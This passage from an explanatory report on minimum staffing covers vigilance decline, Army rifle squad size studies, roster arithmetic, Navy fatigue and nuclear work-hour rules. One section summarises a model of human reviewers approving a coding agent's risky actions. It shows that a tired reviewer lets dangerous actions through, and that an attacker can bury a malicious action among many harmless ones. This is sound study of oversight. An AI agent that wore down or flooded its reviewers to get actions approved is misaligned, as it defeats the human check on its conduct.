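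Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had 74 people supervise a mix of simulated vehicles. Higher operator utilisation went with longer waits caused by inattention. Adding this relationship to their computer model helped it reproduce the results more accurately and better predict the results for other combinations of vehicles. A planner therefore can't measure the waiting time with three vehicles and assume it will be the same with six.

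Most of these experiments combine monitoring with intervening, which makes it hard to tell how much one person can handle when only monitoring. Bogg and Birrell (2025) separated the two in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated self-driving cars in separate 15-minute trials. When a car seemed stuck, the participant handed it to an imaginary second operator.

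Participants monitored best with five to seven cars, and their situation awareness was highest with five. They could handle nine for a short time without doing significantly worse. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage and often called for interventions the car didn't need.

Unnecessary calls for help use up the time of whoever intervenes. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell found that participants were more likely to call for help the longer a car stood still, and that more than half of the unnecessary calls concerned cars that had stopped to let passengers in or out. Better information about why a car has stopped might reduce the number of people needed to intervene, even if the number of monitors stays the same.

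The trials were also unusually eventful. Each car got into a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, so someone watching seven cars saw roughly 42 such situations an hour. We can infer little from the trials about how well the same person would watch seven cars through a quiet night.

### The decline of attention on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to find out and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key.

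Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Most of the decline therefore happened by the second half-hour, long before the end of a normal working shift. When observers alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. A post that uses this rotation needs two people who can monitor, although shift length and sleep also affect how well each person monitors.

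Later researchers asked whether performance declines because observers get worse at telling a signal from the background or because they become less willing to report one when they are unsure. In *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance*, See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) combined 42 studies and found that observers did get worse at telling signals from the background. The size of the decline depended on features of the task, including how fast events came and whether observers had to compare them with a standard held in memory.

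Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) disputed much of this evidence in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*. In many modern experiments, people hardly ever report a signal that isn't there. With so few false alarms, the usual statistics can make growing caution about reporting signals look like a loss of ability to detect them. Observers miss more signals either way, but the remedy might differ. Feedback or practice signals may help someone who has become too cautious, whereas someone who can no longer tell signals from other events probably needs a break.

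Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, and notes that people rate these apparently easy tasks as demanding and stressful. Other researchers think monotony lets the mind wander. If watching is exhausting, giving the monitor a second job will worsen the decline, but if the problem is monotony, a little extra activity might help.

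Some evidence from automated driving suggests that extra activity can help people monitor. In *Supervising the self-driving car* (2023), drivers' situation awareness declined while they passively monitored a simulated car, and activities they chose for themselves counteracted the decline. This doesn't show that it is safe to give a plant operator paperwork, because the operator would choose neither the activity nor when to stop it.

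Rare signals are also easier to miss, even during a short watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets disappeared. This suggests that many of the misses came from people pressing "no" too quickly out of habit. Being able to undo a decision might therefore help a monitor who closes hundreds of harmless alerts, if the system allows enough time to do so.

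The queueing condition does not account for either problem. A monitor who gets one alert a night has a utilisation close to zero and almost no queue, but may be in a poor state to catch that alert. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies study of air traffic control, similarly argued that planners need to consider the whole range of workload, including the low end. An audible alarm reduces the need for constant watching, but somebody still has to judge whether the alarm is real and notice the faults that don't trigger one.

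### A reviewer who tires

People who approve the actions of AI agents may have the opposite problem, getting so many requests that they start approving them automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a coding agent whose risky actions pause until a person approves them. Guard software gives each action a risk score, escalates it (sends it to the reviewer) if the score reaches a cut-off, and otherwise allows it. Lowering the cut-off gives the reviewer more actions to check.

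In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable at the 45th review and reaches the 20% minimum at the 65th.

Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. An author's label and a risk score for each action made it possible to calculate how many dangerous ones would get through at each cut-off:

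| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Showing the reviewer every action was less safe than leaving some to the guard software, because the reviewer was worn out by the time many of the dangerous ones arrived. Even the safest setting let many dangerous actions through. Turan attributes this to weak guard software and a hard set of actions, and claims only that the safest share of actions to show the reviewer is below 100%.

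An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed within capacity until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. Escalating less only delayed the problem, since with 250 harmless actions the attack was as likely to succeed as it was with the first guard.

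A manager can't use these numbers to work out how many approvals a person can handle, because Turan didn't test any people. The main result follows from assumptions about the shape and speed of the decline, as Turan acknowledges. Turan also measured how much reviewers disagree about risk, but used language models playing three different characters as the reviewers.

The fatigue formula also ignores time, so a hundred reviews tire the reviewer equally whether they take an hour or a week, and breaks don't help. It assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is too optimistic. Before using the method for staffing, someone would have to measure how real reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of requests, the time on task and the length of breaks. Turan proposes a study of human reviewers as the next step.

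## What rifle squad studies found about teams too small for both jobs

Queueing formulas can help a planner work out when one monitor is overloaded, but not when a shrinking team has to give up one of its jobs. The US Army has studied the second problem repeatedly since 1946. It wanted its rifle squad, about ten infantry soldiers under one leader, to do two jobs at once and to keep doing both after taking casualties.

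Later writers disagree about what these studies found, and some were arguing for a particular kind of squad. *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* (Karcher, 2002), a thesis for the Army's staff college, argued for squads of eleven. *Development of the Squad* (Hashim, 2000) reviewed the same studies as part of the Center for Naval Analyses' research for the Marine Corps. *Organising Infantry Part 2* (Long, 2015) argued that squads shouldn't try to do both jobs.

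### Covering and moving

The Army calls the combination of the two jobs "fire and manoeuvre", and it takes at least two groups. One stays in place and fires at the enemy to keep their heads down while the other advances. The groups then swap roles, so the squad moves forward in bounds. Each group, called a fire team, has its own leader, and the squad leader directs both.

A squad that can't split this way can still cover or move, but it needs another squad to do the other job. This is the same as what is called single-function operation in other teams.

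The covering team watches while others act, like the monitor in a control room, but it also intervenes by shooting. A panel operator doesn't have to hold back a leak by force, so a planner can't use the number of riflemen needed to pin down an enemy to work out how many people a plant needs at its panel. Squads also face an opponent who is trying to cause casualties. For both reasons, squad sizes don't carry over to other work. The more useful evidence is about how a team that has split in two copes when it loses people.

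### The 1946 conference

After the Second World War, infantry officers met at Fort Benning, Georgia, to discuss what they had learned. A committee of thirty to forty combat veterans considered the rifle squad, which then had twelve men: a leader, an assistant leader, two scouts, three men to operate an automatic rifle, and five riflemen to manoeuvre. According to Karcher, the leader often went forward with the scouts, got pinned down by enemy fire and could no longer control the rest of the squad.

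The committee judged that one man could control at most eight others, even in favourable conditions. It voted 15 to 12 to recommend a squad of nine. Most members expected this squad to either cover or move, because doing both would require more leaders. They later added an assistant leader, who could take charge of a few men if the squad had to split.

The minority wanted squads of seven, grouped in pairs under a section headquarters. Each squad would do one job, and the pair would do both. This would have added twelve men to each platoon, the next larger unit.

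The Marine Corps had already adopted a different solution in 1944, after trying several arrangements during the war. Its new squad had thirteen men, with a leader and three teams of four. Hashim reports that this squad absorbed casualties better than the alternatives and was easier to control.

The Army conference rejected the thirteen-man squad divided into four-man teams. According to Long, the officers thought that after a few losses a squad would have to merge its teams or abandon them, and that reorganising during a fight would add to the confusion. They also doubted that a peacetime army could find enough men for squads that large.

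Adding a third team partly addresses the first objection. If a thirteen-man squad loses four men, the other nine can still form two full teams of four under the squad leader. A nine-man squad with two teams of four has no spare men, so its first casualty leaves either a team short or the squad without a leader.

The conference based its conclusions on experience and ran no trials. A major and two captains testified that most wartime squad leaders lacked the training to cover and move at the same time. Their testimony is evidence about the leaders of the day, many of whom were replacements, as much as about squad size, so better training might have changed the conference's conclusions.

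### Trials in the 1950s

Ney (1965) records in *Organization and Equipment of the Infantry Rifle Squad* that the nine-man squad lasted through the Korean War. During the war, the Army gave each squad a second automatic rifle, which made it easier to form two similar teams. Two influential officers, S. L. A. Marshall and J. C. Fry, pressed the Army to make the teams permanent. Marshall's evidence deserves caution because later researchers discredited his best-known figures on how many soldiers fired their weapons.

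Army units then tested several squad sizes. A seven-man squad did badly in Exercise Follow Me. Karcher says it was harder to control because it had no assistant leader. Hashim says it had one, but he was too busy firing to help. In both accounts, the squad was too small to free anyone to help the leader direct it.

After another exercise in 1955, the 3rd Infantry Division reported that nine men were too many for one leader to control and too few to divide, and it recommended a squad of twelve.

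The Army commissioned a more systematic study in 1956. Researchers compared ten ways of organising a squad. By Karcher's account, the basic groups had four to eight men, including the leader. Army headquarters also asked for a squad of eleven, with a leader and two five-man teams. The researchers measured hits, accuracy, and the amount and spread of fire, and assessed how well leaders controlled their men.

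In open terrain, leaders controlled seven subordinates as well as three. In close terrain or during more demanding tasks, control fell sharply once a leader had more than five. The researchers recommended five as the limit, although Hashim adds that they didn't feel able to generalise about leadership. The difference between the two conditions is as useful to planners as the number, because a supervisor who can direct seven people on a quiet day may not be able to do so in the scenario used to set the staffing threshold.

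Dividing a squad into teams lets it grow without exceeding this limit. In the eleven-man squad, each team leader controlled four men, and the squad leader dealt mainly with the two team leaders.

The study also found that giving half the men automatic rifles produced the most fire but left too few ordinary riflemen to clear trenches and houses. It therefore recommended automatic rifles for no more than about a third of the men.

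The Army adopted the eleven-man squad in the same year. The trials supported it less firmly than its adoption might suggest, because it was the only squad tested that had teams. The researchers couldn't tell how much of its advantage came from the two extra men and how much from its organisation. According to Hashim, they rated the nine-man and eleven-man squads the most effective, with neither clearly better overall, but only the larger one could cover and move at once. He also suspects that Marshall and Fry influenced the Army's decision more than the study did.

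### The field trials of 1961

Five years later, the Army tested squads again at a military reservation in California, this time with new weapons and live opponents. Evaluators first compared squads within three platoons, then had the best type from each platoon compete. Karcher describes seven types:

| Squad | Men | Fire teams | Machine guns | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | Two of four | 0 | Would have to give up its teams after one or two casualties |
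| A2 | 11 | Two of five | 0 | Beat A1 |
| B1 | 8 | None | 0 | Failed the first phase |
| B2 | 10 | None | 0 | Failed the first phase |
| B3 | 9, later 10 | Two of four, later four and five | 1 | Added after B1 and B2 failed |
| C1 | 11 | Two of five | 2 | Beat C2, then won the second phase |
| C2 | 11 | Two of five | 1 | Lost to C1 |

The squads without teams failed mainly because their leaders had too much to control. A leader had to direct some of the men himself while also directing a separate group under his assistant. Hashim describes the same difficulty in Second World War squads, where an assistant took over some of the work but also became another person the leader had to exchange information with. In squads with two teams, the leader could concentrate on decisions.

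The evaluators concluded that a squad divided into teams would have to reorganise as a single group if losses left it with fewer than seven or eight men. It could then give covering fire or move, but not both at once.

The makeup of the winning squad suggests why the limit might be around there. Its 11 men were a squad leader, two team leaders, four men to operate the two machine guns, and four riflemen. The evaluators noticed that after casualties, leaders tended to keep the guns in action by moving riflemen onto them. If the squad lost three men and replaced every missing leader and gunner, only one of the remaining eight would be a rifleman. After a fourth loss, there would be no riflemen left.

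A short-handed squad that fills its covering-fire posts first would still produce plenty of covering fire, but would have little strength for an assault. A short-handed plant team may instead send people to intervene and leave the panel unwatched. Planners therefore need to know which posts a short-handed team will fill first, because the other job will probably stop.

The accounts of this study conflict on how many men a squad with teams needed. Hashim says the testers wanted it to keep at least ten men, including three non-commissioned officers (sergeants or corporals who lead soldiers). An eleven-man squad could then take only one casualty. Karcher says a squad needed ten to twelve men at the start so that its first losses wouldn't force it to reorganise. Ten may have been a safe starting strength and seven or eight the point of collapse, but that doesn't fit Hashim's account, which presents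 ten as a number the squad had to maintain.

Karcher and Hashim also disagree about how much the testers liked fire teams. Karcher calls the report a glowing endorsement. Hashim calls it noncommittal, because the testers thought that in theory the best squad had one machine gun, a leader, an assistant and six or seven riflemen, with no permanent teams.

The evaluators saw squads B1 and B2 fail, but the limit of seven or eight men is less certain. Neither Karcher nor Hashim describes a test that removed men one at a time until a squad could no longer do both jobs, so the figure is better read as the evaluators' conclusion from the trials than as a measured cut-off.

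### What Vietnam veterans reported

In the late 1960s, Army contractors interviewed officers and non-commissioned officers who had served with platoons and squads in Vietnam, and gave a similar survey to students on an infantry career course. Most respondents said a squad went back to being a single group when it fell below seven or eight men, which matches the figure from 1961.

About three-quarters of respondents were satisfied with fire teams, and the rest preferred a leader and an assistant. Around 65% of the veterans and 80% of the students wanted squads of ten to twelve.

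The veterans had seen squads lose people in combat, which no field trial could reproduce. But they were giving their opinions, and they had served in an army that already organised its squads into teams. If the Army had taught them a rule of thumb about when to merge the teams, that could explain some of the agreement with the earlier trials.

### The Infantry Rifle Unit Study

The Army used this survey to prepare its most thorough investigation, the Infantry Rifle Unit Study, which began in 1966. Researchers measured the effects of fire with electronic devices. They looked for the best "basic infantry element" and avoided the words "squad" and "fire team", which might bring in old assumptions.

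Later accounts give different figures for this element:

| | Karcher | Hashim | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended size | Five to seven | At least six | Six, although groups of nine did better |
| How many men one leader can control | Four or five works best | Six or fewer is easier, and problems build up above eight | Most leaders manage five, and have difficulty above eight |
| When the element becomes ineffective | No figure | At five or fewer | Below five |

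The study had several phases and volumes, so the writers may have taken their numbers from different parts of it. Their disagreement matters for a small team because it is about whether a group of five still works.

Karcher and Hashim agree that the basic element could do only one job at a time, so a squad that had to cover and move at once needed two elements. With a squad leader, two elements of five make a squad of eleven, and two of six make a squad of thirteen. A nine-man squad has only four men in each element, fewer than any of the three accounts recommends.

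The researchers also compared complete squads of ten, eleven and thirteen. All three performed well in exercises and computer simulations. The researchers rejected thirteen because it would use too many resources, even though it could withstand more casualties. They recommended eleven for most infantry, and nine for infantry with armoured fighting vehicles because they expected the vehicle to add firepower.

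They considered a full-strength squad of eleven the smallest that could perform every mission the Army required. By that standard, even one casualty would leave the squad too small. The figure of seven or eight applies to a lower standard, whether the squad can still cover and move at all. A squad might meet that standard and still be too weak to take a defended position.

### How many losses a squad can take

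If the smallest workable squad has seven or eight men, a squad of eleven can lose three or four and still do both jobs, while a squad of nine can lose only one or two. Hashim's account supports higher thresholds. He reports from the Infantry Rifle Unit Study that squads in Vietnam stopped splitting into teams once they had fewer than nine men, although elsewhere he says squads of seven or fewer could not do both jobs.

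| Smallest squad that can do both jobs | Basis | Margin with nine men | Margin with eleven men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Lower figure from the 1961 trials and the veterans' survey | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | Higher figure from the same sources | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Hashim on the Infantry Rifle Unit Study | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | Hashim on the 1961 trials | −1 | 1 |

Karcher's own calculation uses a threshold of eight men. A squad of nine breaks at its second casualty, a loss of 22%, while a squad of eleven breaks at its fourth, a loss of 36%. Adding two men makes the squad about a fifth bigger but triples the number of casualties it can take without breaking, from one to three. In any team close to its threshold, one extra person would likewise add little to total strength but a lot to the number of losses the team can survive.

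Hashim reports that infantry squads historically lost an average of 30% of their men, but doesn't say over what period. A loss of that size would leave a nine-man squad with about six men, which is below every threshold in the table, and an eleven-man squad with about eight. Some squads would lose far more than the average, and others would lose nobody.

Losses can also make the leader's job harder, even though he has fewer men to lead. In a full nine-man squad, the leader directs two team leaders, who each direct three men. If the squad falls to seven and merges its teams, the leader may have to direct all six others himself, one more than the limit recommended in 1956.

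Smaller teams would make control easier but leave the squad more fragile. In 1994, Colonel Galen Jackman proposed a ten-man squad with three teams of three. No leader would have more than three direct subordinates, and the squad leader could choose whether one or two teams should provide cover. Karcher thought that one or two casualties would break up this arrangement, and the Army didn't adopt it.

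### Why the Army went back to nine

The Army cut its rifle squad from eleven men to nine during the 1980s, though no squad trial had shown a need for the change. According to Karcher, planners set the size of the whole division first and worked down, so the size of the squad depended on how many soldiers were left.

In 1983, the Army's new chief of staff, General John Wickham, wanted a light infantry division that could deploy quickly, with 10,000 soldiers instead of the 17,773 in the previous plan. In the resulting study, planners cut the squad to nine soldiers in both light and heavy divisions. Karcher says they did so only to save personnel, without considering how this would affect what squads could do. Hashim gives further reasons, including more powerful weapons and the limited space in the Army's new armoured vehicle, the Bradley.

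A 1978 Army study had already recommended nine, but warned that the Army might need to assign eleven men to each squad to have nine in position. The later planners treated nine as the squad's full size, so any soldier who was ill or on leave would reduce its margin before a fight began.

Planners' models made this problem easy to miss. Divisions were too large for field trials like those the Army had run on squads, so planners relied on combat modelling. Taylor, Schmahl and Hashim explained in *Ground Combat Study* (2000) that existing models dealt with combat far above squad level and averaged the results of many small firefights. A division's average strength can appear adequate while many of its squads are one casualty away from losing a function.

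The Bradley had room for six passengers, so planners counted its three-person crew to reach a squad of nine. The crew was supposed to cover the six soldiers on foot with the vehicle's weapons. But the Army's tactics sometimes placed the vehicles more than a kilometre from the objective, while the soldiers approached through vegetation or terrain that shielded them from the enemy but also made it hard for the crews to support them. If the six soldiers met an enemy on the way, they couldn't cover and move without help from another squad.

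The Army reorganised these platoons in 1988 so that they had two squads of nine soldiers on foot. Under the original arrangement, as in a plant that relies on on-call staff, cover might not be available when needed.

In 2020, the Army's Maneuver Battle Lab announced another study of squad size because the Army planned to introduce new weapons. Overt Defense's *US Army Considering Squad Size Change* reported that the Army had already ruled out squads smaller than nine, and that the Marine Corps was experimenting with squads of fifteen. The Army's minimum prevents further cuts but leaves open whether nine soldiers are enough for two teams.

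### The case for one job per squad

Long thinks the Army drew the wrong lesson from its own studies. If casualties quickly destroy fire teams, he argues, the Army should stop relying on them. In his view, a squad should either cover or move, and the platoon leader should pair it with another squad that does the other job. Long draws on a 1990 monograph in which Paul Melody, an Army officer, questioned whether the squad's problem was its size.

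This would have practical advantages. Squads rarely fight at full strength, and a squad with only one job has no teams to rebuild when it loses people. Its leader also has less to learn, which matters if a replacement with little training has to take over. Long adds that the nine-man squad performed well in Korea, and that even Marshall praised it while arguing for a change.

The Korean evidence isn't as clear as Long suggests. By the end of the war, squads had two automatic rifles and often divided informally into teams. Marshall observed that squads in rugged terrain couldn't operate as one group and tended to split up. His observations may be unreliable, but that would also weaken Long's use of his praise.

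Long also claims that none of the later studies disproved the 1946 conference's conclusions. The 1961 trials are a problem for part of his proposal, which would let the second-in-command take charge of a temporary team when the situation required it. The squad leader would then direct some men himself and others through an assistant, the arrangement that failed in squads B1 and B2.

Those trials don't refute Long's main argument. Squads B1 and B2 failed at doing both jobs, and Long doesn't want squads to do both. All three squad types that reached the second phase had fire teams, so the competition between platoons couldn't show how well a platoon of single-job squads would perform. The Infantry Rifle Unit Study partly supports Long, since its basic element could do only one job. But it also supports the eleven-man squad, which puts two such elements under one leader.

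The two sides agree that a nine-man squad with two teams is fragile. According to Overt Defense, a 1990s Army study reached the same conclusion and recommended either using the squad as one large team within the platoon or increasing it to eleven men. The Army did neither at the time.

If each squad does only one job, the minimum staffing requirement applies to the platoon instead. A platoon with three usable squads can have one cover, one move and one in reserve. If only one squad is still usable, the platoon can't do both jobs, just as a broken squad couldn't. The platoon leader must also be able to reach both squads and time their actions, which is harder when they are far apart or can't see each other.

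A workplace could make the same choice by having one crew monitor while another intervenes. Each crew could be smaller than one that had to do both jobs, but neither could count as adequate alone. If the intervention crew were away at another incident, the monitoring crew would be in single-function operation whatever its size, unless some of its members were also qualified and free to intervene.

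## Keeping every post filled through fatigue, leave and resignations

Most teams that monitor and intervene lose people gradually, to holidays, illness, poor sleep and jobs elsewhere. The roster has to allow for all of these to maintain minimum staffing on every shift. Planners can do the arithmetic by hand, but they can easily leave something out.

### From posts to people

A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training keep them away 20% of the time, each works 32 hours a week on average, and the post needs 5.25 people.

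*people needed = posts × 168 ÷ (weekly hours × share of time present)*

The small plant with a threshold of three needs 15.75 people, which rounds up to 16 and leaves only eight spare hours a week. If the outgoing and incoming staff overlap for 15 minutes at each of three shift changes a day, handovers take almost 16 hours a week across the three posts. The plant then needs 16.2 people, so it has to hire a seventeenth.

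The formula treats everyone as able to fill any post. If the three posts need different qualifications, the number of people for each must be rounded up separately to six, so the team grows to 18. A monitoring post where two people relieve each other every half-hour, as in Mackworth's experiment, counts as two posts and needs 10.5 people.

### Places that stand empty

If 20% of the 16 people leave each year, the plant loses 3.2 people a year. If each takes six months to replace, an average of 1.6 positions are vacant at any time.

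*average number of empty places = departures per year × years needed to replace each person*

The plant therefore needs 17.6 places, rounded up to 18, to have 16 people. This still puts only three people on duty, with no margin. Keeping a fourth person on every shift, for a margin of one, would take 21 people. With 2.1 places empty on average, the plant would then need 24 places, six more than before.

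The replacement time runs until the new person can hold the post alone, which may be long after they start work. Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running and take turns being on call for faults. According to *On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on this work, most of these teams don't expect new hires to be ready for on-call duty for three to nine months. If the plant took six months to recruit someone and another six to train them, it would have 3.2 places empty or filled by trainees, and would need 20 places in total.

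Training also takes up experienced people's time. Google describes a new team of seven, four of them new hires, that had three months to prepare to take over three services. The other three first shadowed the outgoing team's shifts, then took over with that team as back-up, and the new hires joined the rotation later. This worked because two teams covered the same services for a while. When someone resigns with a month's notice, their successor usually arrives after they have left, so the remaining staff must train the successor as well as cover the extra shifts.

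Even when the average is right, several people may leave at about the same time. If the 3.2 departures a year come at random and don't influence each other, the chance of being short depends on the number of places as follows:

| Places | Share of the time with fewer than 16 people |
|---|---|
| 17 | 48% |
| 18 | 22% |
| 19 | 8% |
| 20 | 2% |

A team of 18 is therefore large enough on average but short-staffed more than a fifth of the time. Overtime can cover most of these gaps if the normal roster doesn't already depend on it.

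### A full roster of tired people

Keeping people rested is hard when a ship has to fill its watches with whoever is aboard. After two fatal collisions in 2017, the US Navy told commanding officers to set a minimum of seven hours' sleep and limit continuous shifts to eight hours, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue* (2021).

The policy had limited effect. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), based partly on a 2020 survey of a representative sample of officers, estimates that 67% of officers slept five hours or less a day on their most recent deployment. Navy data showed that sailors who went without sleep for prolonged periods could be as impaired as if they were drunk.

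A follow-up, GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023), reports that sailors across the surface fleet averaged 5.25 hours of sleep. The Navy's standard covers the time available for sleep, which should be at least 7.5 hours a day. HSToday quotes a figure of 6.26 hours available from the same investigation. Sailors therefore had about an hour and a quarter less than the standard, and slept for about an hour less than the time they had.

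The average shortfall in enlisted crew, compared with what the ships needed, also rose from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. The Navy had understated the shortfall by comparing the number of sailors with the positions it had funded instead of the positions its workload studies required. A plant could make the same mistake. If it needs 18 people, funds 16 positions and fills 15, it can report one vacancy when it is three people short.

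A team can have enough people and still lack the skills it needs. In a separate review, GAO found that the Navy's calculation rules let junior sailors count as filling senior positions, and recommended removing those rules.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) surveyed executive officers, who are second in command, on 232 ships, with a 91% response rate. Of the respondents, 63% said that the number of sailors assigned made it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea, and 75% reported the same difficulty when sailors had to rely on the available classroom training. These are opinions, but they suggest that extra sailors would help less if they were no better trained.

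By January 2026, the Navy had fully carried out only four of the eight recommendations that GAO made in 2021. It had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and running a fatigue management system. In a Navy survey for the 2022 fiscal year, workload and uncomfortable mattresses were the two leading causes of poor sleep and fatigue. GAO wants the Navy to address both the crew shortages and the mattresses. Planners can't use GAO's findings to estimate how much more sleep a crew would get for each sailor added.

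The timetable matters as well as the number of people. On the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz, researchers studied 77 crew members who worked a rotating schedule of five hours on watch and ten off. They slept about seven hours a day, but at different times on each day of a three-day cycle. On two of those days, they typically slept only four hours before staying awake for 20 to 22 hours. They reported excessive fatigue, and did significantly worse on a test of reaction times and lapses of attention than people whose schedules follow the body clock.

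A schedule of five hours on and ten off takes three people per post. Three people could also work four hours on and eight off, which would give each of them the same hours every day, so a steadier timetable doesn't necessarily need a larger crew. On either schedule, each person stands watch for 56 hours a week with no days off, not counting maintenance or training. Ashore, 4.2 people would share the same post, even without an allowance for absence.

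### What the law allows in a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants have binding limits on working hours for operators, maintenance workers and security staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why the limits don't cover everyone. A tired engineer may get a calculation wrong, but a second engineer has to check it and a third person has to approve it. People with hands-on jobs can make mistakes that do harm before anybody checks them, and so can most people who monitor or intervene.

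The text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Work hours* from the US government's online code of regulations, sets three kinds of limit:

- Nobody may work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, or 72 hours in any seven days.
- People must have at least ten hours off between work periods, or eight if the crew is changing schedules, and a break of 34 hours in any nine days.
- Plants must either give people a minimum number of days off, averaging one to three a week depending on the job and the length of the shift, or keep their average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

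According to the Federal Register (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, argued that the fatigue rules interfered with good safety practices and made workers' lives worse. It proposed abolishing the minimum days off, keeping the breaks and the limits on hours, and reviewing actual hours every quarter instead of every year. The present rule keeps the minimum days off but offers the 54-hour average as an alternative.

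These limits protect individuals from extreme hours, but they don't tell a plant how many people to employ. For three posts, they allow a much smaller roster than the 40-hour calculation does:

| Hours per person | Absence | People needed for three posts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 a week | 20% | 16 |
| 54 a week | 20% | 12 |
| 72 in a single week | None | 7 |

In the last case, each of the seven people would work six 12-hour shifts. A plant could get through a bad week this way, but the limits on average hours would stop it from continuing. An organisation whose normal roster is planned around the legal maximum has no overtime left to cover a resignation.

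Shift length affects how easily a plant can cover for someone who doesn't turn up. A person finishing an eight-hour shift can legally stay for a second one, but a person finishing a 12-hour shift can stay only four more hours, so the plant has to find somebody else in that time. Anyone who has worked 16 hours in one day can work only ten the next.

The rule also requires each plant to review, once a year, the hours people worked and the waivers it granted from the limits, and to judge from them whether it has enough staff for every job the rule covers. The review must cover anyone who averaged more than 54 hours a week in a shift cycle or averaging period, received more than one waiver, or had a fatigue assessment. Any organisation with a roster could do a similar review, because repeated exceptions are an early sign that the roster is too small.

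The limits loosen when staff are scarce or there is more work to do. During the first 60 days of a reactor outage, plants may give some workers only three days off in every 15 and others only one day off in seven, although the limits on daily and weekly hours still apply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC was prepared to exempt plants from the work-hour limits if they asked and managed fatigue in other ways. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, a rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would let plants use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to stay on site.

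An empty post can be more dangerous than a tired operator, so there is a case for these exceptions. But they mean the ordinary limits may not apply in a long emergency. A planner whose worst credible scenario is such an emergency should work out how much sleep people will get, and not assume the law will guarantee it.

### Why Google wants at least eight engineers

Google reserves at least half of its reliability engineers' time for engineering projects and allows no more than a quarter for on-call duty, according to its *Being On-Call*. A primary and a secondary engineer are always on call, in week-long shifts. Limiting each engineer to one week in four therefore takes a team of eight.

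Google recommends at least six engineers at each site when a service is split between two sites in different time zones. Each site can then cover its own daytime, which avoids night shifts and their effects on health. The minimum total rises from eight engineers at a single site to 12 across both, and the sites have to spend time coordinating with each other.

Google's minimum of eight on-call engineers would be about a quarter too few for two control room posts where someone must watch constantly. Those posts need 10.5 people at 40 hours a week and 20% absence. Eight can be enough for on-call work because an engineer can sleep or do other things until an alert arrives, and then typically has five minutes to respond for urgent services or 30 minutes for others.

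A team of eight engineers also has no room for departures, because if one leaves, the other seven are each on call 29% of the time, above Google's limit. With the plant's turnover and replacement time, the team would have an average of 0.8 places empty, so by Google's reasoning it would need nine places to stay within the limit.

Google also allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because it found that each takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report. Incidents don't arrive evenly, so shifts need spare capacity, as in the queueing examples, and Google says the typical day should have no incidents.

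A team can also be too large. Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system, and may not discover the gaps in their knowledge until something breaks. Google therefore wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two on-call roles to fill in each of a quarter's 13 weeks, a single-site team should have no more than 26 engineers if each needs one turn, or 13 if each needs two. Adding people to reduce fatigue eventually leaves each engineer with too little practice, unless drills make up for it.

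### When one resignation leads to another

The table of empty places assumed that people leave independently. In practice, a resignation gives everyone else more work, which may persuade another person to go. The plant's three posts need 504 hours of work a week however many people share them:

| People on the team | Weekly hours each, when not absent |
|---|---|
| 16 | 39 |
| 14 | 45 |
| 12 | 53 |
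| 10 | 63 |

Each departure adds more hours to each remaining person's week than the one before. Going from 16 people to 15 adds fewer than three hours a week per person, while going from 11 to 10 adds almost six.

Whether the team recovers depends on how many further resignations each one causes before a replacement is ready:

*total resignations from one initial departure = 1 ÷ (1 − further resignations caused by each one)*

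If each resignation causes half a further resignation on average, one departure leads to two in total, counting the first. If each causes 0.8, the total is five. At one or more, people leave faster than the team can replace them until somebody reduces the workload or brings in help. Faster replacement reduces how many further resignations each departure causes, because the remaining staff do the extra work for less time. Google sometimes lends an overloaded team an experienced engineer, who can help within days, whereas a new hire may need months.

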